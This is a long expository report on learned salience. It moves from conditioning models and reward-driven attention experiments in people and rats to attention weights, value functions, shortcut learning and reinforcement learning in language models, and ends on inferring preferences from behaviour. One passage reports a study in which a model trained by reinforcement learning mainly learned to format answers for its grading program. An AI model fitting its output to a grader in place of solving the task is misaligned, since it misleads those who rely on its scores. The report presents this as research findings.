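The same is true of formal work on machines. Rakow's *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines a set of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if leaving out any part of it would make the system do worse. When a self-driving car approaches a crossing, the colour of the pedestrians' shirts is irrelevant. The number of pedestrians may be relevant if the car is trying to save time, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker. This definition fits the ordinary idea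 of relevance closely. But Rakow assumes that designers have already settled which objects and relationships the system can have beliefs about, so the method can only select from those.

Even when an agent can represent everything it needs, the way it divides the world into features affects what it ignores. Gabaix gives the example of someone predicting how fast real wages will grow. If she sees wage growth and inflation as separate numbers, she may pay too little attention to inflation and predict too much growth. If she sees a single number for wage growth after inflation, she won't make this mistake. Her goal is the same in both cases, and she could calculate the single number from the other two.

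An agent could set aside some effort for things it hasn't thought of. If its plans keep failing for reasons it can't explain, it can estimate how much effort avoiding those failures would be worth, and put up to that much into looking for the cause. This would help the assistant that ignored parking, which would have a long record of late arrivals. But the estimate doesn't show the agent where to look, and this approach wouldn't protect the first guest with an allergy, because there would be no earlier failures to prompt a search.

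## Do animals and people learn what to notice separately from what they want?

An agent that can't calculate what deserves its attention may still learn it from experience. Psychologists have studied this mostly through conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, signals another event, such as food. Their models use separate numbers for how noticeable a cue is and how much reward the animal expects after it.

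Experiments mostly support the view that animals and people learn what to notice separately from what they want. People keep noticing colours that used to earn them money, and the options that come to mind depend more on what was good in the past than on what is good now. But reward shapes both noticing and wanting, and a sudden bodily need can change both at once.

### Two numbers for each cue

The standard model of conditioning is the Rescorla-Wagner rule from 1972, a close relative of the rules that train value functions in AI systems:

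ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the cue's learned value, or how strongly the animal expects a reward after it, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. α is the cue's salience, and β is a learning rate that depends on the reward. λ is the size of the reward that arrives, and ΣV is the sum of the learned values of all the cues present. The last part of the rule, λ − ΣV, is therefore the prediction error.

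Suppose a rat hears a loud tone (α = 0.5) and sees a dim light (α = 0.1) just before each delivery of food, with β = 0.4 and λ = 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the tone gains 0.2 and the light 0.04. On the second trial the error is 0.76, and they gain 0.152 and 0.030. On the third it is 0.578, and they gain 0.116 and 0.023, which brings the tone's value to 0.47 and the light's to 0.09. Learning stops when the two values add up to 1, with the tone at 0.83 and the light at 0.17. The light predicted the food just as well as the tone did, but it ended with less value because it was less salient. Even in this simple model, then, what an animal notices can affect what it wants.

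The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats α as fixed. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals learn α too, and that they come to pay more attention to good predictors. As *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness* explains, his theory compares the error a cue would make by itself with the error of the other cues present. Attention to cue A rises if

|λ − V_A| < |λ − V_r|

where V_r is the total value of the other cues. Otherwise it falls. The size of the change is proportional to the difference between the two errors.

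In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed almost the opposite. In their theory, which *The ecology of human fear* summarises, attention to a cue depends on how surprising the outcome was last time:

α on this trial = |λ − ΣV| on the previous trial

An animal would then attend closely to a cue while learning about it and stop once the cue had become a reliable signal.

The table compares the two theories for a tone that always comes before food. A background light is on whether or not food arrives, so its value stays at 0. For simplicity, the tone's value follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule with fixed α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, although in the full theories a change in α would also change how fast V grows. In the Mackintosh column, α starts at 0.5 and changes by half the difference between the errors.

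| Trial | Tone's value before the trial | Tone's error | Next α (Mackintosh) | Next α (Pearce-Hall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

There is evidence for both theories. According to *Statistical Regularities Attract Attention when Task-Relevant*, some experiments found that people attend most to cues with uncertain outcomes, as the Pearce-Hall theory predicts, while others found that predictable cues attract attention. Activity in the amygdala of rats and humans also tracks the α of the Pearce-Hall theory. A cue that is rewarded half the time is a good test, because Mackintosh's theory predicts that it will get less attention than a cue that is always or never rewarded, and the Pearce-Hall theory predicts that it will get more. *Reward Draws the Eye, Uncertainty Holds the Eye* used such cues as distractors and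 found that reward attracted the eye and uncertainty kept it there.

Both theories are probably partly right, since an animal needs reliable cues to decide what to do and uncertain ones to learn more. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* describes hybrid models that include both effects.

### Colours that used to pay

*Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011) tested whether people still notice things that no longer bring a reward. In training, 26 people searched for a red or green target among shapes of other colours and reported the direction of a line inside it. One target colour usually paid 5 cents and the other usually paid 1 cent.

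After 1,008 trials, the payments stopped and the task changed. People now had to find the one shape that differed from the rest, and the researchers told them to ignore colour. The target was never red or green, but on half the trials one of the other shapes was. These are the average response times in milliseconds, including those from a shorter version with 24 new people and payments twice as large:

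| Training | No red or green shape | Low-paying colour | High-paying colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials | 665 | 673 | 681 |
| 240 trials | 667 | 675 | 682 |
| 240 trials, tested again 4 to 21 days later | 614 | 624 | 630 |

People were about 16 milliseconds slower when the high-paying colour was present, even though they knew it didn't matter. They were also 66 milliseconds slower to respond to a target that appeared where the high-paying colour had been on the previous trial, which suggests that the colour had drawn their attention to that spot.

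To check whether people had simply got used to looking for red and green, the researchers gave 10 people the same training for a flat fee, with no payment for each correct answer. The colours did not slow them down. The group was small, but the result makes habit a less likely explanation.

The distraction is a mild salience failure, because an irrelevant feature slowed people who were trying to find the odd shape. The delay was only about 2%, and they made no more errors than usual.

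Other experiments have found similar effects, though not under all conditions. In *Attentional capture by Pavlovian reward-signalling distractors in visual search* (2019), Watson, Pearson and colleagues found that distraction persisted after rewards stopped, even though the rewarded colours had never been the target. In Anderson, Laurent and Yantis's *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), however, the extra distraction from a previously rewarded colour faded over several hundred trials. *Distraction driven by reward history* found the same trial-to-trial pattern of distraction whether the training rewards were money or contributions to environmental sustainability. Participants' environmental attitudes made no detectable difference, so the effect may not depend much on how strongly someone wants the reward.

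*The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) showed that people may have to attend to a feature before reward can make it distracting. In the task, 153 participants looked for a diamond among circles. They weren't told that the colour of one circle signalled whether a fast answer would earn 10 times as many points. On a few trials, half the participants also had to report that circle's colour, and the other half had to report which side it was on.

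The high-value colour slowed the colour group by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-value colour did. In the location group the difference was 1.2 milliseconds, which could easily be chance. The researchers then combined their results with those of similar experiments. The effect size (the average slowdown divided by how much it varied between people) was 0.36 when people had a reason to attend to the colour or knew what it meant, and 0.08 when neither was true. An earlier analysis of many kinds of experiment had found an average effect size of 0.35.

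Learned salience therefore seems to be real but less automatic than it first appeared. The result also fits the example of the assistant that never learned that parking mattered because it never looked at parking. Rewards may do little to draw a learner's attention to a feature it wasn't already attending to when it received them.

### Levers and salt

Once rats learn that a lever signals food, some go straight to the food tray when the lever appears, while others approach the lever and nibble it. Psychologists call the first group goal-trackers and the second sign-trackers. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues used two lines of rats, one that reliably became sign-trackers and one that reliably became goal-trackers. The lever appeared for eight seconds, and then food arrived elsewhere in the cage.

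Both groups learned at about the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. But the sign-trackers were more willing to poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear, even when no food followed. As the sign-trackers learned, the lever also triggered more and more dopamine (a chemical nerve cells use to signal each other) in a part of the brain involved in motivation. This did not happen in the goal-trackers. Ordinary rats that didn't come from either line showed the same difference.

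The researchers then gave some rats a drug that blocks dopamine during the first seven sessions and tested them without it in the eighth. The goal-trackers behaved as if they had learned normally, but the sign-trackers showed no attraction to the lever. So a rat can learn what a cue predicts without being drawn to it. Dopamine's role is probably less clear-cut, since later work with more selective drugs found that one type of dopamine receptor matters for both kinds of learning. But Neuroscience News reports that a more recent study from Sara Morrison's lab at the University of Pittsburgh also found that sign-tracking and goal-tracking are different learning processes.

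These results separate attraction from prediction, which is slightly different from separating noticing from wanting. The rat's attraction to the lever, which researchers call "incentive salience", includes both noticing and wanting, because the lever is hard to ignore and the rat will work to get it.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that this pull can change without new learning. They taught rats that one lever signalled a squirt of salt water into the mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

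After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in before. The next day, the researchers presented the salt lever without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When the researchers brought the salt water back, the rats tasted and liked it but became no keener on the lever. Some days later, when their salt levels were normal again, the attraction had largely gone.

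The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain this, because it predicts that V would stay negative until the rats tasted the salt in their new state. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what their bodies needed, and in this case what they noticed changed together with what they wanted.

### What comes to mind

People have to think of an option before they can choose it. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people think of options using "cached" values, which record how good each option has usually been. On their account, people then work out which of the few options that come to mind would be best in the current situation.

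In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, working out the current value of an action took time that the agent could have spent acting. The most successful agents considered only 2 to 12 actions, unless past and current values matched perfectly. In that case, acting on habit alone was best. Choosing which actions to consider by their cached past values worked much better than choosing them at random.

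To see whether people work this way, the researchers asked 185 people what they would cook after dental surgery if they had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed a lot of chewing. The participants listed every dish that had come to mind, then rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it met those restrictions.

The dishes that came to mind scored above the middle of the scale for general liking 66% of the time, but for suitability only 49% of the time. The dishes people chose scored above the middle for suitability 85% of the time. In another version, 90 people had to cook for a friend who was allergic to seeds and disliked moist food, and they would not eat any of the meal themselves. The dishes that came to mind still depended mainly on what the cook liked.

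The researchers also asked how often people ate each dish, since people might simply think of the ones they eat most often. General liking was a better predictor of what came to mind.

What people remember about food is hard for an experimenter to control, so the researchers also trained people to connect each month of the year with a number of points, from 1 to 12. They then offered money for naming a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and told people that the old points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more points were still more likely to come to mind. After a month came to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

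This effect was fairly small. In the first of these experiments, each extra point raised the odds that a month came to mind by about 3%. The worst months also came to mind slightly more often than middling ones, so extreme values may also make a month more likely to come to mind. In a later experiment with 1,787 people, months with higher values came to mind more often when all the points were gains, but not when they were all losses.

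The results fit the proposal well, especially for familiar choices like food. They also show how someone with a sound goal could miss the best option. The people cooking for a friend judged dishes by the friend's needs, but chose from a list shaped largely by their own tastes.

### Looking longer

Noticing can also affect a choice after every option is in view. In Krajbich, Armel and Rangel's *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (2010), 39 people rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers modelled each choice as a running score that starts at 0. The person chooses the left item if the score reaches +1 and the right item if it reaches −1. In each millisecond, apart from random noise, the score moves towards the item the person is looking at by

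d × (value of that item − θ × value of the other item)

where *d* is a constant that sets the speed. If θ were 1, it wouldn't matter where the person looked. The best fit for the group was θ = 0.3, so the item a person wasn't looking at counted for only 30% of its value.

If the left snack is rated 5 and the right snack 8, the score moves right in proportion to 8 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.5 while the person looks at the right snack, and left in proportion to 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 2.6 while they look at the left one. Someone who looks at the lower-rated snack for long enough can therefore choose it.

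The model correctly predicted that people would tend to choose the item they had looked at longer, even after the researchers accounted for the ratings. People looked left first 74% of the time, rather than looking first at the food they preferred, and those who most often looked left first also chose the left item more often.

It is less clear how much of this is cause and effect. The model implies that where people look last should matter more when both foods are very appealing, but the same data show no such pattern. People may sometimes decide first and then look at their choice while they reach for the button. But in other experiments that controlled how long people looked at each option, looking at an option longer also made people more likely to choose it, so looking probably has some effect of its own.

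### When the wrong things stand out

Addiction may be the clearest case of learned salience working against a person's goals. Someone can sincerely intend to give up a drug, yet a familiar bar or a friend's lighter can still take over their thoughts. Anderson and colleagues suggest that such distraction may partly be an ordinary process gone wrong. In their first experiment, the previously rewarded colours were more distracting to people who were impulsive or could hold less in visual memory, though the link with impulsivity did not appear in the shorter version of the experiment.

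In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed a similar explanation for psychosis. Dopamine normally helps mark events as important. Kapur argued that in psychosis the brain releases it at the wrong times, so that a stranger's cough or a passing car seems full of meaning. In his account, a delusion is the person's attempt to explain why these events seem important. Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine and so reduce the feeling of importance, but they don't remove the explanation, which may be why delusions often take weeks to fade.

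The evidence that dopamine is involved is fairly strong. Brain scans have repeatedly shown that people with schizophrenia produce more of it, on average, in the region that Kapur's theory concerns. The evidence about salience itself is more mixed. In 2009 Jonathan Roiser and colleagues tested patients on a task in which one feature of a picture predicted money and another predicted nothing. Overall, the patients responded to the useless feature no more than healthy people did, but patients with delusions responded to it more than those without. The patients were taking antipsychotics, which should reduce the effect if Kapur is right, so the overall result is hard to interpret.

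Kapur's theory also separates noticing from believing only at first. The person may start with sound goals and an irrelevant event that seems important, but soon forms a false belief that makes other events seem important too.

### Is learned salience just another kind of value?

Reward seems to train both what people notice and what they want, so one could argue that learned salience is just learned value. *The effect of reward and punishment on the extinction of attentional capture* (2025) describes a model like this, in which the attention a cue receives depends directly on the absolute size of its learned value. An agent would then need only one number per cue for both salience and value.

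But one number can't also represent uncertainty. Suppose a blue light always comes before one food pellet, and a green light comes before two pellets half the time and none the other half. Both bring one pellet on average, so V should settle at about 1 for each. In the Pearce-Hall theory, α falls to 0 for the blue light because there is no prediction error left, but stays at about 1 for the green light because the prediction is always off by one pellet. The same 2025 paper cites several experiments in which distractors with more variable rewards attracted more attention.

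Noticing and wanting can also change at different times. In *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024) had people win lemons and bananas by looking quickly at a diamond. One fruit was worth 500 points and the other 10, and the colour of a nearby circle signalled which was available. Anyone who looked at the circle first lost the fruit, but people still looked at it, more often when it signalled the valuable fruit.

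The researchers then told 51 of these people that both fruits were now worth 10 points. Everyone could state the new values, but they still looked more often at the colour that had signalled the more valuable fruit. This was true even of those who could see which fruit they won on each trial. When the researchers raised the less valuable fruit to 500 points for another 55 people, the difference in how often they looked at each colour also remained.

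In a further experiment, the two fruits swapped values. Knowing about the swap didn't reverse where people looked. The pattern reversed only after they had won the fruits at their new values. Le and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to retrain their attention only when one reward is still better than the other. What these people wanted changed as soon as they heard about the new values, but what they noticed changed later or not at all.

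The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever are an exception, since they needed no new experience. Perhaps a bodily need acts directly on the circuits that make a cue attractive, while news about the price of a lemon doesn't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because experiments in which people ate or drank until they were full had mixed results. In one, a cue for the smell of chocolate seems to have become less attractive, while in others, cues for a drink did not. De Tommaso and Turatto (2021), in *Testing reward‐cue attentional salience*, noted that only a few studies had examined whether a cue's attractiveness follows changes in the value of its reward.

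Reward trains much of what people notice. But even if learned salience is a kind of value, it can still reflect past rewards after a person's goal has changed. Correcting the goal then doesn't immediately correct what the person notices. In the search tasks, this slows people by a few milliseconds or loses them some points. The effect could be much larger when people have to think of the options themselves, because they can't choose an option, such as a dish to cook, that never comes to mind.

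## How do trained networks come to use some information and ignore the rest?

A neural network, like an animal in a conditioning experiment, learns which information to use from how its predictions turn out. Training strengthens the connections that carry useful information, but it doesn't reinforce the use of information that never affects the score. The network therefore comes to rely on features that helped during training, especially those that were easy to extract. These may not be the features that matter in later situations.

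A language model mostly learns which information to use and which to ignore while predicting human text, before anyone gives it a task. Reinforcement learning then seems mainly to change when the model uses abilities it already has.

### The attention formula

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The attention mechanism updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, usually only earlier ones and the token itself. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. (This kind of value has nothing to do with value functions.) The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value gets through:

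attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^score over all the tokens)

Suppose the text is "Sam avoids nuts" and the network is updating "nuts". In this made-up example the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), so *d* is 4 and √d is 2.

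| Token | Key | Query × key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0) | (0.49, 0) |
| avoids | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 3) | (0, 2.00) |
| nuts | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

The last column adds up to (0.58, 2.09). The network puts this sum through another learned step and adds the result to the vector for "nuts", which now carries the information that somebody avoids them. A large model has hundreds or thousands of these units, called attention heads, and each computes queries, keys and values in its own way.

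### Attention weights are only part of the story

A network's salience function includes its attention weights, the values those weights multiply, and all the later steps that process the result, so attention weights alone don't directly measure salience.

The clearest evidence is the "attention sink". Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to assign them even when no token is useful. In most models the weight then goes to the first token, usually a meaningless marker that opens the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model that gave this token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of almost 80% in Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, on a typical prompt.

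They also examined a head in a smaller model, Gemma 7B, that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token isn't an apostrophe, the head puts its weight on the opening marker. The marker's value vector is very small, so the head changes almost nothing. In the table above, "avoids" has two thirds of the weight but would contribute only 0.02 if its value were (0, 0.03).

The marker still has a use. When Barbero and colleagues removed it and changed one word of the text, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect of the change spread much further through the network than it did with the marker in place. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites a recent analysis in which the sink carries information about the whole input and affects what the model writes.

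In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied older networks that read text one word at a time. They compared each word's attention weight with the effect of deleting the word. The average correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also change the weights drastically without changing the output. In one negative film review, the network gave a lot of weight to the word "waste", but its output stayed the same when they moved that weight to "was".

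Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but did not accept the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text after training, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. A classifier that separated hockey posts from baseball posts scored 0.942 out of 1 with learned weights and 0.934 when every word was weighted equally.

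Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On a test of finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital notes, it scored 0.753 with these weights and 0.404 with equal ones. The weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

More recent work on language models supports both sides to some extent. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that the average attention weight across all heads predicts the effect of deleting text quite well in some models and very badly in others. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head gave high weight to the distances of the three field goals, while other heads gave high weight to unrelated words.

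They therefore deleted random pieces of text from 2,000 examples and learned how much to rely on each attention head. The resulting formula predicted the effects of new deletions about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new text. Attention weights can be good evidence of which information a model uses, but only after someone has checked which heads matter.

### Learning a value function

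The attention formula describes how information moves through a network, but training determines which information moves. In reinforcement learning, much of this can depend on a value function. The usual way to learn one is temporal-difference learning, which compares two successive estimates. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ V(next situation) − V(current situation)

where *r* is the reward for the step and γ is the discount on later rewards. The agent then changes its estimate by a fraction η of the error:

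new V(current situation) = old V(current situation) + η δ

The Rescorla-Wagner learning rule also uses a prediction error, but it has no term for the next situation. A rule with that term lets an agent learn from a step that brings no reward but leads to a better situation.

Say an assistant reads a request, checks the calendar and books a restaurant, and receives a reward of 10 only for the booking. If γ is 0.9, η is 0.5 and all the estimates start at 0, they change as follows:

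| | Reading the request | Checking the calendar | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 attempt | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After 2 attempts | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After 3 attempts | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Eventually | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Value estimates spread backwards from the reward, so the agent can eventually tell that an early step was useful without waiting for the outcome. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) applies this to agents that act through text. In a task that requires a hot mug, a vital step may add only a brief confirmation to the text but greatly raise the chance of success. A good value function responds to that chance, so it comes fairly close to measuring relevance.

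### Features that never affected the reward

An agent in a rich world can't store a separate estimate for every situation, so it estimates value from features. In the simplest case,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and each step of learning changes the weight w_i by η δ x_i. Suppose x₂ is 1 if the calendar contains an allergy note and 0 if it doesn't. If the training calendars never contain such a note, x₂ is always 0 and its weight never changes. If notes do appear but the reward is the same with or without them, the errors push the weight up about as often as down once the other features account for the reward. In both cases, training gives the network no lasting reason to use the note in its decision.

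This could easily happen by accident. For example, the simulated guests might never fall ill, or the program that gives the rewards might check only that a booking exists. Such a gap in training would also give the assistant no reason to care about allergies, so it could cause a goal failure as well as a salience failure.

Discarding useless distinctions is often a good thing. Researchers call it state abstraction when an agent treats different situations as the same because the difference doesn't affect what it is trying to predict or achieve. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applies a similar idea to an agent's model of the world. Two models are "value equivalent" if they produce the same updates,

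E[r + γ V(next situation)]

for a chosen set of value functions and ways of acting. For a robot that makes tea, a model that includes the colour of the walls and one that leaves it out should give the same updates, so the robot can use the simpler one. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models built on this principle can do better than conventional ones of the same size, because they don't waste capacity on irrelevant details. Grimm argues that the principle helps to explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

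But two models that are equivalent for one set of rewards may not be for another. If someone asks the robot to paint the kitchen, the wall colour matters, but the simpler model doesn't contain it.

Varied training reduces this problem. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) shows that an agent trained on diverse rewards implicitly encodes how its environment works, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can handle many goals. These results are strong reasons to expect broadly trained agents to overlook less, but they don't guarantee that an agent represents allergies if none of its training goals depended on them.

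A single reward can teach an agent a good deal. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent trained to collect rewards in a game. They made small changes to the situations it faced and recorded how its value estimates changed. The network had learned when it could collect a diamond, and that food and water affect health. It also used the number of items it was carrying to judge how much reward remained in the game. This is sensible in ordinary play but could mislead an agent that starts with a full bag.

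The reward doesn't fully determine what an agent learns to ignore. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) cites evidence that, even on identical tasks, agents that learn value functions come to ignore different things from agents that adjust their actions directly.

### Why easy features win

Several features often predict the same answer, and networks don't always rely most on the feature that predicts it best. In one example of this "shortcut learning", image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, so a classifier might misidentify a hairless cat because its wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's. Researchers have also described a "simplicity bias", in which a network may favour a feature with a simple relationship to the answer over a more complicated feature that predicts it better.

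In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how predictive a feature is from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its availability. They trained networks on artificial data with two features. The "core" feature indicated the right answer 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was no more predictive, but they made it more available by giving it a larger scale.

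When the shortcut and the other feature were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the shortcut. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times larger than the other feature, they still relied on it more than an ideal classifier would. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut, while purely linear ones showed very little bias.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed a simplified nonlinear network with two layers. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

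a × μ

where *a* is the feature's scale and μ measures how well it separates the two answers. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The worse feature would therefore dominate if its scale were about 24% larger.

The same thing happened with photographs of birds. The bird indicated the right answer 99% of the time, but as the researchers made the background more predictive, the networks made many more mistakes on pictures where the bird and the background indicated different answers. The increase was much larger than it would be for an ideal classifier. Removing patches or colour from the background improved the results.

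An easy feature can also prevent a network from learning about a harder one. Once the easy feature has removed most of the error, little is left to drive further learning, just as the loud tone left little for the rat to learn about the dim light. Suppose users list their allergies on a form 95% of the time, and the calendar always contains them. After an assistant has learned to read the form, checking the calendar would improve its answer in only one allergy case in 20, so it would be slow to learn to check the calendar, if it learned to at all.

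Availability and predictiveness may be harder to separate in real data than in these experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut became more closely correlated with the right answer. When there were two shortcuts, the measure could miss the one the network learned later. Removing the most obvious shortcut may therefore leave another in place.

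### What predicting text makes salient

While a language model learns to predict text, its loss on each token is its surprise at the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token. Say a story mentions early on that Sam avoids nuts. If using this fact raises the probability of a later word from 0.1 to 0.6, the loss on that word falls by about 1.8. Training thus rewards the model for noticing the fact, although nobody has asked it to keep Sam safe.

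Millière and Buckner give a simple example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", so a model must use "keys" and ignore "cabinet", which is nearer. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model got worse at choosing the verb, which shows that it had been using that information.

People write about what matters to them, so a model that predicts their writing should learn a lot about relevance. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant. This seems a good explanation of how a model can connect a nut allergy with macarons without special training.

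But information that helps a model predict text doesn't always matter for a decision. A writer's past spelling mistakes help it predict the next one, but they don't help it choose a restaurant. People also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. Someone who describes booking a dinner may not say that they checked the calendar first. Because writers omit steps like this, a model could learn many facts about allergies but very little about when to check for them.

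### What reinforcement learning changes

Many developers then use reinforcement learning to turn a "base" model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that reasons at length before answering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this training teaches new skills or better use of old ones. The 2026 revision compares nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

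They first sorted sentences from the reasoning models' written work by the kind of step each represented, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a pattern that made the base model take that step when added to its internal activity. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model determined when to add a pattern and which one.

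For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on mathematics problems, although the researchers intervened on only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For the largest of the four, the base model solved 69.5% of a set of school-level problems, the hybrid 95.5%, and the reasoning model 97.2%.

When Venhoff and colleagues chose the kind of step at random in two of the pairs, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, down from about 77%. It also did much worse when they intervened at random moments. For four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, the method closed only about 8% of the gap on average. Imitation seems to teach more new skills, though the patterns may just have fit these models poorly.

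This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use skills they already had. In this report's terms, it changed the salience of those skills. A base model may be able to check its work but fail to do so when it would help.

Later studies reached similar conclusions by other methods. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait"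 did not reproduce the rest of the gain.

A few changes can still have a large effect, because each one influences everything the base model writes afterwards. In this experiment, the answers became nearly twice as long.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal features of another small model during training. The features that grew stronger mostly represented arithmetic symbols and the layout of the answer, while some features for the objects and units in the problem grew weaker. Strengthening the first group in the base model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But this measure required answers in a particular format, and accuracy changed much less when format was ignored. The model had mainly learned from the reward to present its answers in a way that the grading program could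 read.

Du and colleagues also found that much longer training improved the reasoning itself, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when they ignored the format. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the base model lacks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves selection when the base model can already succeed, but may produce new abilities on problems near the limit of what the model can do.

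The experiments by Venhoff, Zhang, Du and their colleagues all used mathematics problems and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance may differ for larger models trained on long practical tasks. Mathematics problems also state nearly everything that matters for solving them, while an assistant has to find out some of what matters for its task.

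## Can an observer tell what an agent overlooks from what it does not care about?

An observer who sees only what an agent does usually can't tell what it overlooks from what it doesn't care about. One booking can't show whether the dinner agent missed the nut allergy or didn't care about it, and watching more bookings may not help. The agent scores a restaurant as c − w × p, where *w* is its concern about a reaction and *p* is its estimate of the risk, so *w* and *p* affect the score only through their product. An agent with a *w* of 100 that treats every risk as a tenth of its true size makes the same bookings as an agent with a *w* of 10 that judges risks correctly.

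An observer can make progress by assuming something about how the agent's attention works, by changing what the agent sees, or by looking inside the agent. All three methods require assumptions, but some of these are easy to defend.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which says what it wants, and a planner, which turns that into behaviour:

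planner(reward) = behaviour

The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes, including overlooking an allergy note. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, any reward fits the behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward was.

The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, but three of the simplest are useless:

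- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just produces the behaviour.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and always takes the best next action.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always takes the worst next action.

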